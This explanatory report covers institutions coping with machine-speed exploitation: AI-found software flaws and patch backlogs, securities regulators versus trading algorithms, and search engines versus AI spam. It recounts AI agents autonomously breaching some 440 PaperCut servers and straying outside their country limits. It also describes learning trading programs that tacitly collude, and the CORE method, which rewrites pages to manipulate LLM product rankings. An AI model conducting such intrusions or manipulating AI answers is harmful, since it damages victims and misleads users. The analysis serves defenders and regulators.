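Discovery sped up in 2026. Software makers and researchers disclosed 10,740 flaws in August, more than double the 5,045 in January. Attackers exploited an average of 18 flaws a month between January and August, up from 10.5 a month in 2025. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11. These figures come from Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), as summarised by Woollacott (2026) in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

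Excluding zero-days, attackers began using about 2.5 already-patched flaws a month in 2025 and 7 a month in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from attacks that installing patches promptly would have prevented. Google's researchers think attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to search for unknown flaws.

*Google* (Greig, 2026), a news report on the same study, gives the example of a serious flaw that a security company's AI agent found in BeyondTrust, a program for giving staff remote access to computers. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more had joined by the seventh day. The defenders' AI had found the flaw first, but announcing it left customers who did not update in time worse off.

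Other companies saw no surge in attacks. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) found that the number of published flaws grew by 45% from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while the number of flaws newly known to be under attack grew by 10%. These newly attacked flaws equaled 1.4% of the number published, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025. Rapid7 counted 8,539 new high- and critical-severity flaws in the second quarter of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, but the number that attackers newly exploited stayed at about 40.

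These companies count different things. VulnCheck's list gained 495 flaws in six months, many of them years old and a third in systems for running websites, while Google counted 141 in eight months. VulnCheck's and Rapid7's figures also stop in June, before the two busiest months in Google's count. Attacks often start long after a flaw is published, so flaws disclosed this summer may still add to the total. VulnCheck did see one sign of faster attacks, as the median time from a flaw's publication to the first evidence of its use fell from 120 days to 80.

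### PaperCut, hour by hour

A campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and offices use to manage printing, shows how fast an attack can move once it starts. GreyNoise, a security company that watches attackers through a network of decoy machines, reconstructed the timeline. PaperCut published a security advisory on Thursday 27 August 2026. At 14:44 UTC the following Monday, an attacker who probably spoke Russian set up an empty workspace for AI agents, which ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek inside OpenAI's Codex software.

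The agents read the advisory, prepared an attack and tried it on a small test network. They broke into their first victim, an organisation in Australia, at 18:39, just under four hours after starting. By 21:00 they had full control of its network.

The main campaign began at 08:30 the next morning, with hundreds of agents. They broke into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They also found and fixed a bug in their own tools without stopping. By the afternoon of 2 September they had broken into at least 440 PaperCut servers belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education.

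The time to exploit, as Mandiant defines it, was about four days rather than the four hours, because the attacker started work only on the Monday. Four days is close to the average for 2023. AI shortened the attacker's work far more than it shortened the time customers had to update. A school that installed the fixed version over the weekend was safe, while one that took Verizon's median of 43 days would have finished on 9 October.

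No administrator can respond to an alert in 26 seconds, so the first 11 organisations could have protected themselves only by preparing in advance. But four-fifths of the victims were compromised after the first hour, some more than a day later. A warning that reached every PaperCut customer that morning might have protected many of them, if someone had been ready to take the servers offline.

The agents gained full control at only 12 organisations, taking between 5 and 144 minutes. The number was low partly because the attacker didn't follow up on every break-in, so the other 383 organisations may have been lucky rather than well defended. Ordinary precautions did help in places. A commercial firewall stopped at least one attempt, and some of the organisations that lost control had never patched flaws from 2021.

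The attacker had trouble controlling the agents too. The agents had a list of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China, but 20 of the 440 servers were in those countries. GreyNoise doesn't know why. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warned in November that attackers in general are moving to autonomous attacks.

### Ten thousand flaws in a month

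Defenders have used the strongest models to find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview before any public release. Within a month, Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Several of the organisations told Anthropic that they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before.

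Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. The model rated 6,202 of its findings there as serious. By 22 May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. Anthropic had told the projects about 530 serious flaws, and the projects had patched 75.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number: most of the 90-day period still lay ahead, some projects patch flaws without announcing it, and many of the volunteers who maintain these projects already had too much to do. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies that used another Anthropic model to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. These companies employ people to fix the code and don't have to persuade anyone else to accept the change,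 which probably matters more than which model found the flaw.

The later figures look much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic's public ledger contained 37,966 findings and only 217 fixes. Since early September the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Schneier had already called the data "fishy" in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), and complained that Anthropic would not release the details.

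But 217 out of 37,966 probably understates the share of real flaws that have been fixed. The total counts the model's raw findings, which Anthropic (2026) defines on its dashboard as every crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. Many will turn out to be harmless or duplicates. The ledger also seems to miss fixes, since VulnCheck traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, more than twice the number of fixes listed.

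VulnCheck takes the ledger's 1,670 duplicates as evidence that outsiders are finding the same bugs while Anthropic's reports are pending. But according to the dashboard, a duplicate means that two of Anthropic's own findings were the same bug. The rate of repair is therefore uncertain, although both companies agree that bugs are being found much faster than they are fixed. Attackers had used 2 of the 442 published flaws by November.

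### When the reviewers can't keep up

The number of reports of software flaws has grown faster than the number of people who can judge them. NIST, the American standards agency, received 263% more submissions to its National Vulnerability Database in 2025 than in 2020, and a third more in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Experts cited by Greig expected 96,000 new entries in the CVE catalogue by the end of 2026.

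The effect is easier to see at curl. In September 2025 the team was receiving three or four reports a week. By May 2026 it was receiving more than one a day, and for several days in October about ten a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* for 24 October 2026. In earlier years many reports written with AI had been nonsense. Those arriving from about March 2026 were long, detailed and often correct, which made them harder to dismiss.

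For each report, the team has to check the claim, write a patch, work out when the bug first appeared and draft an advisory. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every working day on this and expected no outside help. The earlier calculation of repair queues suggests that a team that falls slightly behind every week soon has a backlog it can't clear.

The curl team refused all security reports from 1 July until 3 August so that its members could rest (Stenberg, 2026, *curl summer of bliss*). During that time, anyone who wanted to report a flaw had to wait, but an attacker who found one could use it immediately.

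In October the team went further and began handling flaws of low or medium severity in public, keeping only high and critical ones private. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, explains that over 90% of reports fall below the high level, and that an open process lets anyone help to assess and fix them. But attackers can also read about these flaws before a patch is out, which the secrecy of the 90-day convention was meant to prevent.

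Serious flaws still get a quick response. In October the curl team brought a release forward by two weeks to fix a high-severity flaw, only the third since 2021. Anthropic had found it using AI, after years of careful review had missed it. The release fixed 24 flaws, and Stenberg then prepared 55 patches for older versions that some customers still use. A month later, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl another 45 findings. *Daniel's week* for 14 November 2026 reports that the team had confirmed five as security flaws and considered almost all the rest ordinary bugs. Most of these were small jobs, but they fell to the same few people.

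Such teams can also shrink. One member of curl's security team stepped down in October. *Daniel's week* for 16 October 2026 reports that the maintainers of Mbed TLS, a library for encrypted connections that curl supports, announced the same month that they would stop work on it in April 2027. If nobody replaces them, flaws found in the library after that may have no official patch.

### Proving that a flaw cannot exist

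The curl team could avoid much of this work if it knew that a certain kind of flaw was impossible. *Formal verification* aims to prove this. Someone states a property, such as "this program never reads memory it has already released", and writes a mathematical proof that the code has it, and a computer checks every step. The proof covers all the inputs in its scope, so it rules out even flaws that nobody has found yet.

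Until recently, formal verification was too expensive for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

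The serious flaw in curl was that the program kept using memory after releasing it, a type of error that such proofs can rule out. A team with a proof against all errors of this type would no longer have to find and repair them one at a time. An attacker with a better model would gain nothing by searching for them in the code the proof covers.

The scope of a proof can be narrow, however. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proof shows that single-threaded test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A larger input or a program that does several things at once could still fail. A proof about memory also doesn't show that only the right people can approve a payment. To prove that, somebody would have to state the rule precisely, and the rule may have gaps, just as a law may. The 123 libraries are also a small part of the code in use, and developers have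 to update the proofs as the code changes.

### Replacing the internet's cryptography

The slowest repair may be one that began in earnest in December 2026. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the American government first. They have not named the algorithms and are keeping their methods secret.

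The companies and Britain's cybersecurity agency see no immediate threat to the public. The agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The Financial Times reported that the work does not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on.

A weakness of this kind is in the mathematics, so users have to move to a different algorithm rather than correct a few lines of code. Replacements already exist. In August 2024, NIST published its first standards for cryptography that should resist quantum computers, nearly eight years after asking for proposals. The two companies say the new weaknesses don't affect these standards. Both have brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027, and on 2 December the National Security Agency urged operators of the most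 sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" theirs.

So the change will take months even for two companies with ample money and a strong reason to hurry. In 2025 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre set 2035 as the target for organisations to complete the move. Both ends of a connection have to support the new algorithm before either can use it, and some bank cards, cars and industrial machines have the old one built into parts that nobody can update remotely.

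Secrecy gives everyone else some time, but probably not nine years. Two companies' models found weaknesses at about the same time, so a third company's model may soon find some too. Other developers also now know that there are weaknesses to find.

AI systems are also searching the replacements for flaws. On 30 November Anthropic published a new quantum attack on certain problems in lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind two of the main new standards. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break either standard. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to keep switching to the new standards.

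Switching protects only messages sent afterwards. An eavesdropper who has stored earlier encrypted messages can wait until somebody publishes or rediscovers a way to read them, and no update can protect those copies.

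## Trading algorithms and securities regulators

For about twenty years, computer programs have traded shares faster than any person can react, while regulators still work through consultations and hearings. Regulators' dated orders and fines provide the longest record of programs acting at machine speed under rules that people write and enforce. Because people designed most of the trading strategies, the record is better evidence about speed than about machines finding loopholes by themselves.

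The table measures each delay from the start of the harm. In the *flash crash*, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within one afternoon. *Spoofing* means placing orders that the trader intends to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, did this by computer. Knight Capital was an American broker whose software malfunctioned. Jane Street is an American firm that trades with its own money, and Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats are two small, related Indian firms. Nobody has yet proved the allegations in the Indian cases.

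| Case | Harm | First measure | Lasting rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | 20 minutes | 35 days: halts for single stocks | 25 months: price bands approved; about a decade more for a full audit trail | Only Sarao's, below |
| Sarao's spoofing | At least 12 days, April 2010 to March 2014 | 5 years: arrest | July 2010: ban on spoofing | 6½ years: $38 million in sanctions |
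| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | Knight's own staff stopped it | In force since 2011 | 14 months: $12 million |
| Jane Street (alleged) | 21 days, August 2023 to May 2025 | 22 months: trading ban | 24 months: cap on positions during the day | None so far |
| Prrsaar and Chaubara (alleged) | December 2025 to June 2026 | 9 months: trading ban | None so far | None so far |

### Limits agreed in advance

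The flash crash wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings* (2010). The quickest response came from an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which paused trading in the main stock-index future for five seconds. The price then began to recover. No official could have made that decision in time. The exchange had chosen the trigger beforehand, so a computer could apply it at once.

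An automatic pause of this kind is called a *circuit breaker*. Individual stocks had none that worked across all the exchanges, so the exchanges proposed one. About two weeks after the crash, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, asked for public comment on the proposal. On 10 June the SEC (2010) approved rules that pause trading in a stock if its price moves 10% or more within five minutes. The rules began as a pilot for the S&P 500 companies, and in September the SEC extended them to the Russell 1000. This was fast for a public rule, probably because nobody defended the crash and a five-minute pause did little harm to honest traders.

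A halt starts only after some trades have taken place at bad prices, but price bands block such trades. The band for heavily traded stocks is 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes, according to Retirement Income Journal. If a stock has averaged $100, nobody can trade it below $95 or above $105. The SEC approved the bands on 31 May 2012, according to Kelley Drye's *SEC Approves SRO Proposals to Address Extraordinary Volatility in Individual Stocks*, and the exchanges planned to introduce them the following February.

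Improving records took much longer than introducing trading halts. According to the dates in the CFTC's *STAFF REPORT ON MAY 6, 2010 MARKET EVENTS*, the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates futures, took nearly five months to publish their final report on the crash. In 2012 the SEC ordered a consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders across the American stock and options markets, which the industry took about a decade to complete. A halt requires only a price and a clock, but exchanges and brokers had to agree on the database's formats, its costs and how to protect customers' data.

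Brokers can also stop bad orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires them to have controls for this, including preset limits on credit and capital, as WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains. Knight Capital's trading system failed a year after the rule took effect. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had installed new code incorrectly, which revived an old function that did not register when an order had been filled. In 45 minutes the system sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, and Knight lost over $460 million. Before the market opened, another internal system had sent staff 97 emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

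Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving its system with those coming in. The system sent about 1,500 orders a second on average, so a limit of 100 outgoing orders per customer order would have stopped it in about 14 seconds. This was a malfunction rather than an exploit, and Knight itself was the main victim. But the case suggests that a rule requiring automatic limits works only as well as the limits firms build. The SEC brought its first case under this rule only after Knight's loss.

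### Five years without a conviction

Congress banned spoofing in July 2010, but prosecutors did not win their first criminal conviction, of the American trader Michael Coscia, until November 2015. DW's *'Flash crash' trader pleads guilty in US* (2016) reports that the trader Sarao became the second person convicted of spoofing. His program pushed the price down by placing large sell orders, which it then cancelled, allowing him to buy at a lower price.

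The CFTC found that Sarao had manipulated the market on at least 12 days between April 2010 and March 2014, according to MLex's *Flash crash trader pleads guilty, agrees to $38 million fine* (2016). He was therefore still spoofing more than three years after the ban, because the authorities could not reliably distinguish spoofing from millions of ordinary cancelled orders.

BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader's 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* describes how Sarao taught investigators to spot cheats in the order book, after which the government reprogrammed its detection software. More than a dozen other people have faced spoofing charges since. In January 2020, nearly ten years after the flash crash, a judge sentenced Sarao to a year of home detention, partly because of this help, as the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020)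 reports.

How much Sarao contributed to the crash is disputed. In their final report in 2010, the regulators put more weight on one fund company's automated sale of about $4 billion in futures.

### India's case against Jane Street

A circuit breaker cannot stop an exploit that works through small price movements. On 17 January 2024 India's Bank Nifty index, which tracks 12 banks, rose by about 1.3% in eight minutes. That is far below the American thresholds, but India's securities regulator, SEBI, alleges that Jane Street engineered much of the rise and made a large profit from it.

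SEBI's order appears in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025). It concerns options, contracts whose value depends on the price of a share or the level of an index on a set date. People trade options in enormous quantities on the day they expire. Trading in Bank Nifty options that January day, measured by the equivalent value of shares, was 353 times the trading in the banks' shares. A firm that moved the share prices a little could therefore change prices in a much bigger market.

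According to SEBI, Jane Street bought bank shares and related futures worth ₹43.7 billion that morning, which supported the index. Meanwhile, it used options to bet on a fall, with positions equivalent to ₹321 billion, 7.3 times as much. From late morning it sold the shares and futures, and the index fell. In a simplified calculation, if the purchases pushed prices up by 1% and the sales reversed the rise, the firm would lose about ₹0.4 billion on the shares and futures and gain about ₹3.2 billion on the options. SEBI put the actual profit from Bank Nifty options that day at ₹7.3 billion.

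The group also avoided a narrower rule, which bars foreign investors in India from buying and selling the same shares within a day. The rule did not cover Jane Street's Indian subsidiary, which did the share trading. SEBI acknowledged that this arrangement did not specifically break the rule. It relied instead on broad bans on fraud and market manipulation, which work like the standards tax courts use against schemes nobody foresaw.

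SEBI opened its inquiry because of press reports in April 2024 about an American lawsuit in which Jane Street accused former traders and a rival firm of taking a secret strategy for trading Indian options. The exchange examined the trades from July to November and sent Jane Street a warning letter in February 2025. SEBI lists three more days of alleged manipulation that May, with gains of ₹3.7 billion. On 3 July it banned the group from trading and demanded a deposit of ₹48.4 billion (about $570 million), its estimate of the illegal gains on all 21 days. The ban ended later that month after Jane Street paid the deposit, under terms set out in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025).

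Jane Street denies manipulation and has told the appeal tribunal that earlier reports by the exchange and SEBI found no evidence of it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). If that account is accurate, officials with access to very detailed trading data disagreed about whether the conduct was abuse. The firm also wants SEBI to hand over more trading records, a request the regulator calls "absurd" (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data*, 2026). On 21 October 2026 the tribunal heard the last submissions on that request and said it would rule later (Business Standard, *Jane Street appeal*, 2026). SEBI's investigation was still under way, more than three years after the first day on its list.

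SEBI wrote a new rule before it finished the case. In September 2025 it announced a ₹50 billion cap on a trader's intraday net position in index derivatives. The position it described for 17 January 2024 was more than six times that size.

The next alleged case involved derivatives on single shares, which this cap does not cover. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that Prrsaar and Chaubara allegedly moved the prices of smaller companies' futures to profit from options. The authorities noticed much faster than before. Their surveillance systems flagged large profits on options alongside losses on futures for the same shares, much like the pattern in the Jane Street order. The smaller stocks may also have made the pattern easier to see. The exchange questioned Prrsaar within about three months of the first suspect trades,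 and Prrsaar stopped trading with its own money. But the authorities then found a similar pattern at Chaubara, and in September 2026 SEBI barred both firms and froze ₹281 million.

### Programs that learn to hold back

In all these cases people had designed the strategy, or at least the software. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied trading programs that work out their own strategies, using a simulated market in which several programs know something about an asset's true value that other investors don't. All of them would earn more if they traded cautiously, because large orders move the price and reveal what the programs know.

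Two traders can earn more if both limit their purchases, but each is then tempted to buy more. Suppose both know that an asset is worth $12 more than its current price, and each unit either of them buys raises the price they both pay by $1. If each buys 4 units, the price rises by $8 and each earns $4 a unit, or $16. If each buys only 3, the price rises by $6 and each earns $18. But if one then buys 4 while the other still buys 3, the first earns $20 and the second $15. Human traders might use a secret agreement to keep each other at 3. When both buy 3, other investors lose out because the price reflects only half of the hidden $12 instead of two-thirds.

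The programs used *Q-learning*, a simple form of reinforcement learning, in a repeated version of a standard model of trading, as Yang (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, explains in comments on the study. A Q-learning program keeps a score for each order it could place in each situation. After a trade it updates the score for the order it chose:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + ρ × best score in the next situation),

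where α is the speed of learning and ρ is the weight on future profits. It usually picks the order with the highest score and occasionally tries another.

Dou and his co-authors found that such programs kept their profits above the competitive level "without agreement, communication, or intent". This happened in two ways. The first arose when there was little random trading and enough investors ignored information. The programs then learned to use the price as a trigger. When one of them placed a large order, it moved the price, and the others responded with large orders of their own, which made the first order unprofitable.

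The other route was a flaw in how the programs learned. Suppose a bold order earns $60 or loses $20 with equal probability, for an average of $20, while a cautious order always earns $18. If future profits are ignored, α is 0.1 and the bold order's score starts at $20, a single loss lowers it to $16, and the program switches to the cautious order. It then rarely tries the bold order again, so it has little chance to correct the score. An early win would raise the score to $24, but the program would keep placing the bold order and later losses would bring the score down. Scores that are too low therefore last longer than scores that are too high. If every program learns this way, they all become cautious and earn profits like those of a cartel.

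The law may have trouble with both, because American price-fixing law requires an agreement and the ban on spoofing depends on an intention to cancel the order. Courts and regulators can infer intent from behaviour, as SEBI did when it argued that Jane Street's repeated losses on shares made sense only as part of manipulation. But a program that has learned to hold back places the same kind of modest, profitable orders as a careful, honest trader. Banning communication between these programs would not help either, since they never communicate.

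Brown (2025) replies to the study in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without any agreement. This is a fair objection to the word "collusion", and a regulator would need a good reason to punish a firm for caution that is legal in a human trader. But the objection does not show that other investors are unharmed. A regulator could avoid the argument about intent by testing programs together in a simulated market before approving them, and rejecting combinations that keep profits too high. But the test would itself be a proxy, and firms could train their programs to pass it.

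The study provides evidence of what simple programs can do in a simulation, but doesn't show that they do it in real markets. In a real market, a newcomer that trades more boldly could take some of the profit, though newcomers that use the same learning method may soon become cautious too. The researchers told Fortune (2025) that such work can help regulators understand gaps in existing rules.

### Powers that few other institutions have

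Markets have kept working throughout, which supports the view that institutions will cope with fast AI systems. The losses were not trivial, but they are hard to attribute. SEBI's research found that 93% of more than 10 million individual traders in Indian futures and options lost money over three years, and suggested that manipulation might account for some of the losses.

Securities regulators also have unusual advantages. Exchanges record every order with a time stamp, so SEBI could reconstruct Jane Street's trading minute by minute, even months later. Firms need permission to trade, and a regulator can withdraw it or make them deposit disputed profits before they trade again. Exchanges can stop trading in seconds and cancel obviously mistaken trades. By contrast, a tax authority usually sees a scheme only when the return arrives, and a school inspectorate cannot pause exams while it investigates.

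Even with these powers, supervisors acted as fast as the algorithms only where they had agreed beforehand on what counted as harm and could measure it automatically. A sudden 10% fall meets both conditions, but spoofing and the alleged manipulation in India did not, and those cases took years. Other institutions could copy part of the method. A benefits office could automatically pause payments when claims under one provision rise tenfold in a day, as long as it decided in advance how to protect people with urgent needs.

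An off switch works best when the regulator knows whose program to stop. In February 2025, SEBI, India's securities regulator, announced rules requiring orders from individual investors' trading algorithms to carry an identifier so that an exchange can trace them. Most AI agents that file forms or publish web pages carry no comparable identifier, and their users don't need a licence.

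## Search engines against mass-produced spam

Anyone can publish a web page without a licence, but a search engine can demote or remove any page from its results without a hearing, a consultation or the publisher's consent. Fast Company Middle East's *Is Google getting worse?* puts Google's share of the world's searches at 90%, so Google rarely has to coordinate with rivals. If spammers can keep up even with Google, slow procedures can't be the only reason loopholes stay open.

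### How signals become targets

A search engine can't directly measure whether a page is useful, so it ranks pages by proxies called signals. Site owners who know a signal can change their pages to score better on it, which is called search engine optimisation (SEO). Much of this is honest, such as giving a page a clear title.

Google's early success depended on PageRank, a formula that scores a page higher when more pages link to it and gives more weight to links from high-scoring pages. Website owners responded by buying links. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) found 32 near-identical websites full of generic articles on subjects such as jewellery and science. None carried advertising, but all linked to customers of SAPE, a Russian network that sells links. Search engines also match the words of a search, so spammers fill pages with likely search terms.

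Search engines use a site's reputation as a signal, but spammers can buy or borrow it. HackySackGame.com showed only a placeholder page in 2013 but later hosted injury advice, and CGS.org, once the address of a research nonprofit, later carried blog posts on topics from weather to tattoos. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that doesn't require buying a domain. The spammer puts an advertisement into a web address on a trusted site, the site repeats the text on the page it returns, and the search engine lists that page. The spammers had abused tens of thousands of high-ranking sites this way.

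### Google's repairs

Google runs spam classifiers continuously. It also makes unannounced daily adjustments, which PPC Land, a marketing news site, distinguishes from the larger updates that Google names. Spam updates target sites that break Google's policies, while core updates reassess the overall quality of pages and come every three to five months on average. Google can also penalise a site by hand or rewrite its policies.

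Google's Panda update in 2011 demoted "content farms", which paid writers very little to produce huge numbers of shallow articles. Its Penguin update in 2012 targeted bought links and pages stuffed with keywords. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced policies against the reuse of expired domains, "site reputation abuse", in which outsiders publish on a trusted site to exploit its ranking, and "scaled content abuse", in which large numbers of pages are made mainly to manipulate rankings and not to help readers.

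Google's earlier policy targeted automatically generated text. The new one applies whether software or people wrote the pages, so Google no longer has to prove that a machine wrote them. In legal terms, Google replaced a rule with something closer to a standard. Google expected this update and its earlier work together to cut low-quality, unoriginal content in results by 40% (*New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*), and it later put the reduction at 45%. Outsiders can't check either figure because Google has not published the underlying data.

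Named spam updates have since become more frequent. Google lists their roll-out times on a public status page. The September 2026 update took nearly 14 days (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*).

| Spam update | Days since the previous one began | Roll-out time |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 250 | 26 days, 15 hours |
| March 2026 | 210 | 19½ hours |
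| June 2026 | 92 | 2 days, 1 hour |
| August 2026 | 55 | 2 days, 16 hours |
| September 2026 | 37 | 13 days, 16 hours |

These times cover only one step of the patch cycle. Google doesn't disclose when it first noticed the spam that an update targets, or which sites it demoted, so nobody outside the company can calculate the exposure window.

### A year of product searches

The best independent record of what such updates achieve is *Is Google Getting Worse?* by Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024). They ran 7,392 searches like "best headphones" and "best anvils" in August 2022, then repeated them about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023, saving the top 20 results each time. They collected Google's results through Startpage, a service that passes searches on to Google, and also searched Bing and DuckDuckGo.

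They looked especially at affiliate links, which, as Fortune (2024) explains, earn a site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys the product. Honest reviewers use these links too, but a site that ranks well can earn commissions whether or not anyone has tested the product. About 2% of pages in a large sample of the web had affiliate links, compared with 29% of Google's results and just over 40% of Bing's and DuckDuckGo's. Higher-ranked pages had more of these links on average, and their text was more repetitive. Of the sites that appeared most often, the researchers classed 9% as outright spam on Google, 23% on Bing and 31% on DuckDuckGo.

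Google made eleven substantial updates during the study. Spam sites often vanished within two weeks of an update, but affiliate pages slowly regained ground before the next. Bevendorff and his colleagues describe the updates' effect as noticeable but "mostly short-lived". Google's results still improved somewhat over the whole year, and Bing's most link-heavy pages lost almost 70% of their affiliate links between February and August 2023. The vocabulary on the pages kept getting less varied on all the engines.

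The headline of 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* overstates the study's findings. Google replied that the researchers had looked only at product reviews, and that they had found Google improving and ahead of other engines. Both points are fair. Product reviews attract unusually heavy spam because they earn commissions, so the study is weak evidence about non-commercial searches, such as those for bus timetables. But commercial searches are also where attempts to game rankings should appear first, and even frequent updates only contained the problem there.

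Speed was not enough partly because a demoted spammer can start again under another name. Suppose a review site needs 500 articles and earns $20 a day once it ranks well. If freelancers charge $10 an article, the site costs $5,000 and takes 250 days to pay for itself. If AI writes the articles for 10 cents each, the site costs $50 and pays for itself in two and a half days. If a search engine demoted the site after 37 days, the owner would lose $4,260 with freelancers but make $690 with AI. To make the AI site unprofitable, the engine would have to catch it within two days of it ranking well, which only the engine's continuous classifiers could do.

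### AI-written pages on the web and in results

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

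Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI in only 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, counting the pages that one detector flagged. Visokay and colleagues corrected for detectors' mistakes and left out pages with very little text, which may explain part of the gap between the two estimates. Bestvater and colleagues' figure rises to over a third for pages published since ChatGPT's release, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew Research Center, which published the study.

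AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues put its share at 11.6% on the most-linked domains and 27.5% on the least-linked. A search engine that favours well-linked sites will therefore tend to show a smaller share of AI-written pages than the web as a whole contains, even if it can't recognise them.

In 2025, He and Govindan put 10,000 how-to questions to Bing and classed a site as machine-written if most of its text appeared to be. By this measure, 13.6% of the sites Bing returned were machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches had at least one such site in the top ten. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at an average position of 11.7 compared with 11.2. The share of machine-written sites was higher in Bing's results than in the researchers' sample of the wider web, where it was 7.3% for all sites since 2020, but lower than the 25% among sites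 that first appeared in early 2025. The study did not cover Google's results.

Some machine-written sites may be useful, but others look like clear cases of scaled content abuse. One group of 18 sites shared an advertising account and had published over 290,000 posts. Each site covered a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait.

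Detection also becomes less reliable as models improve. The method developed by He and Govindan missed only about 2% of machine-written sites in tests on older models. In September 2026 they built 67 new sites with the updated AI tool from Wix, a website company, and the method missed all of them. A commercial detector caught all 67, but using it to check 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for their method. Google can spend more than a small research team, but it also has far more sites to check. A policy based on why someone made the pages is less vulnerable to this problem than one based on who or what wrote them.

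### Influencing AI-written answers

Many people now read an answer written by AI instead of a list of links. An AI search system retrieves web pages, passes them to a language model and returns one answer that cites some of them. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and found that AI had written about 16% of the sources the chatbots cited.

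Repairs to ordinary search rankings may not protect the AI summaries that Google places above its results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that nearly 30% of the domains cited in these summaries did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. The cited domains were more credible on the whole than those on the first page, but Google now has to keep spam out of both its rankings and the sources its summaries cite.

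*Generative engine optimisation* (GEO) means writing or placing pages so that AI answers will cite or recommend them. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) credits a 2024 study with first showing, in controlled settings, that several kinds of edit could make a page more visible. Kong, Wang and colleagues tested such edits on real web pages in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026). For each of 80 invented brands, they published six pages about products with identical specifications and almost identical prices. They left one page in plain text and rewrote each of the others with a different GEO method. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the six links and asked for a ranking.

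A method called CORE automates the search for an exploit, with almost immediate feedback. It has a language model rank the pages, revises the text in response and repeats. If the wording made no difference, each page would come first about 17% of the time. Pages rewritten by CORE came first 76% of the time on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, while the plain page never exceeded 10%.

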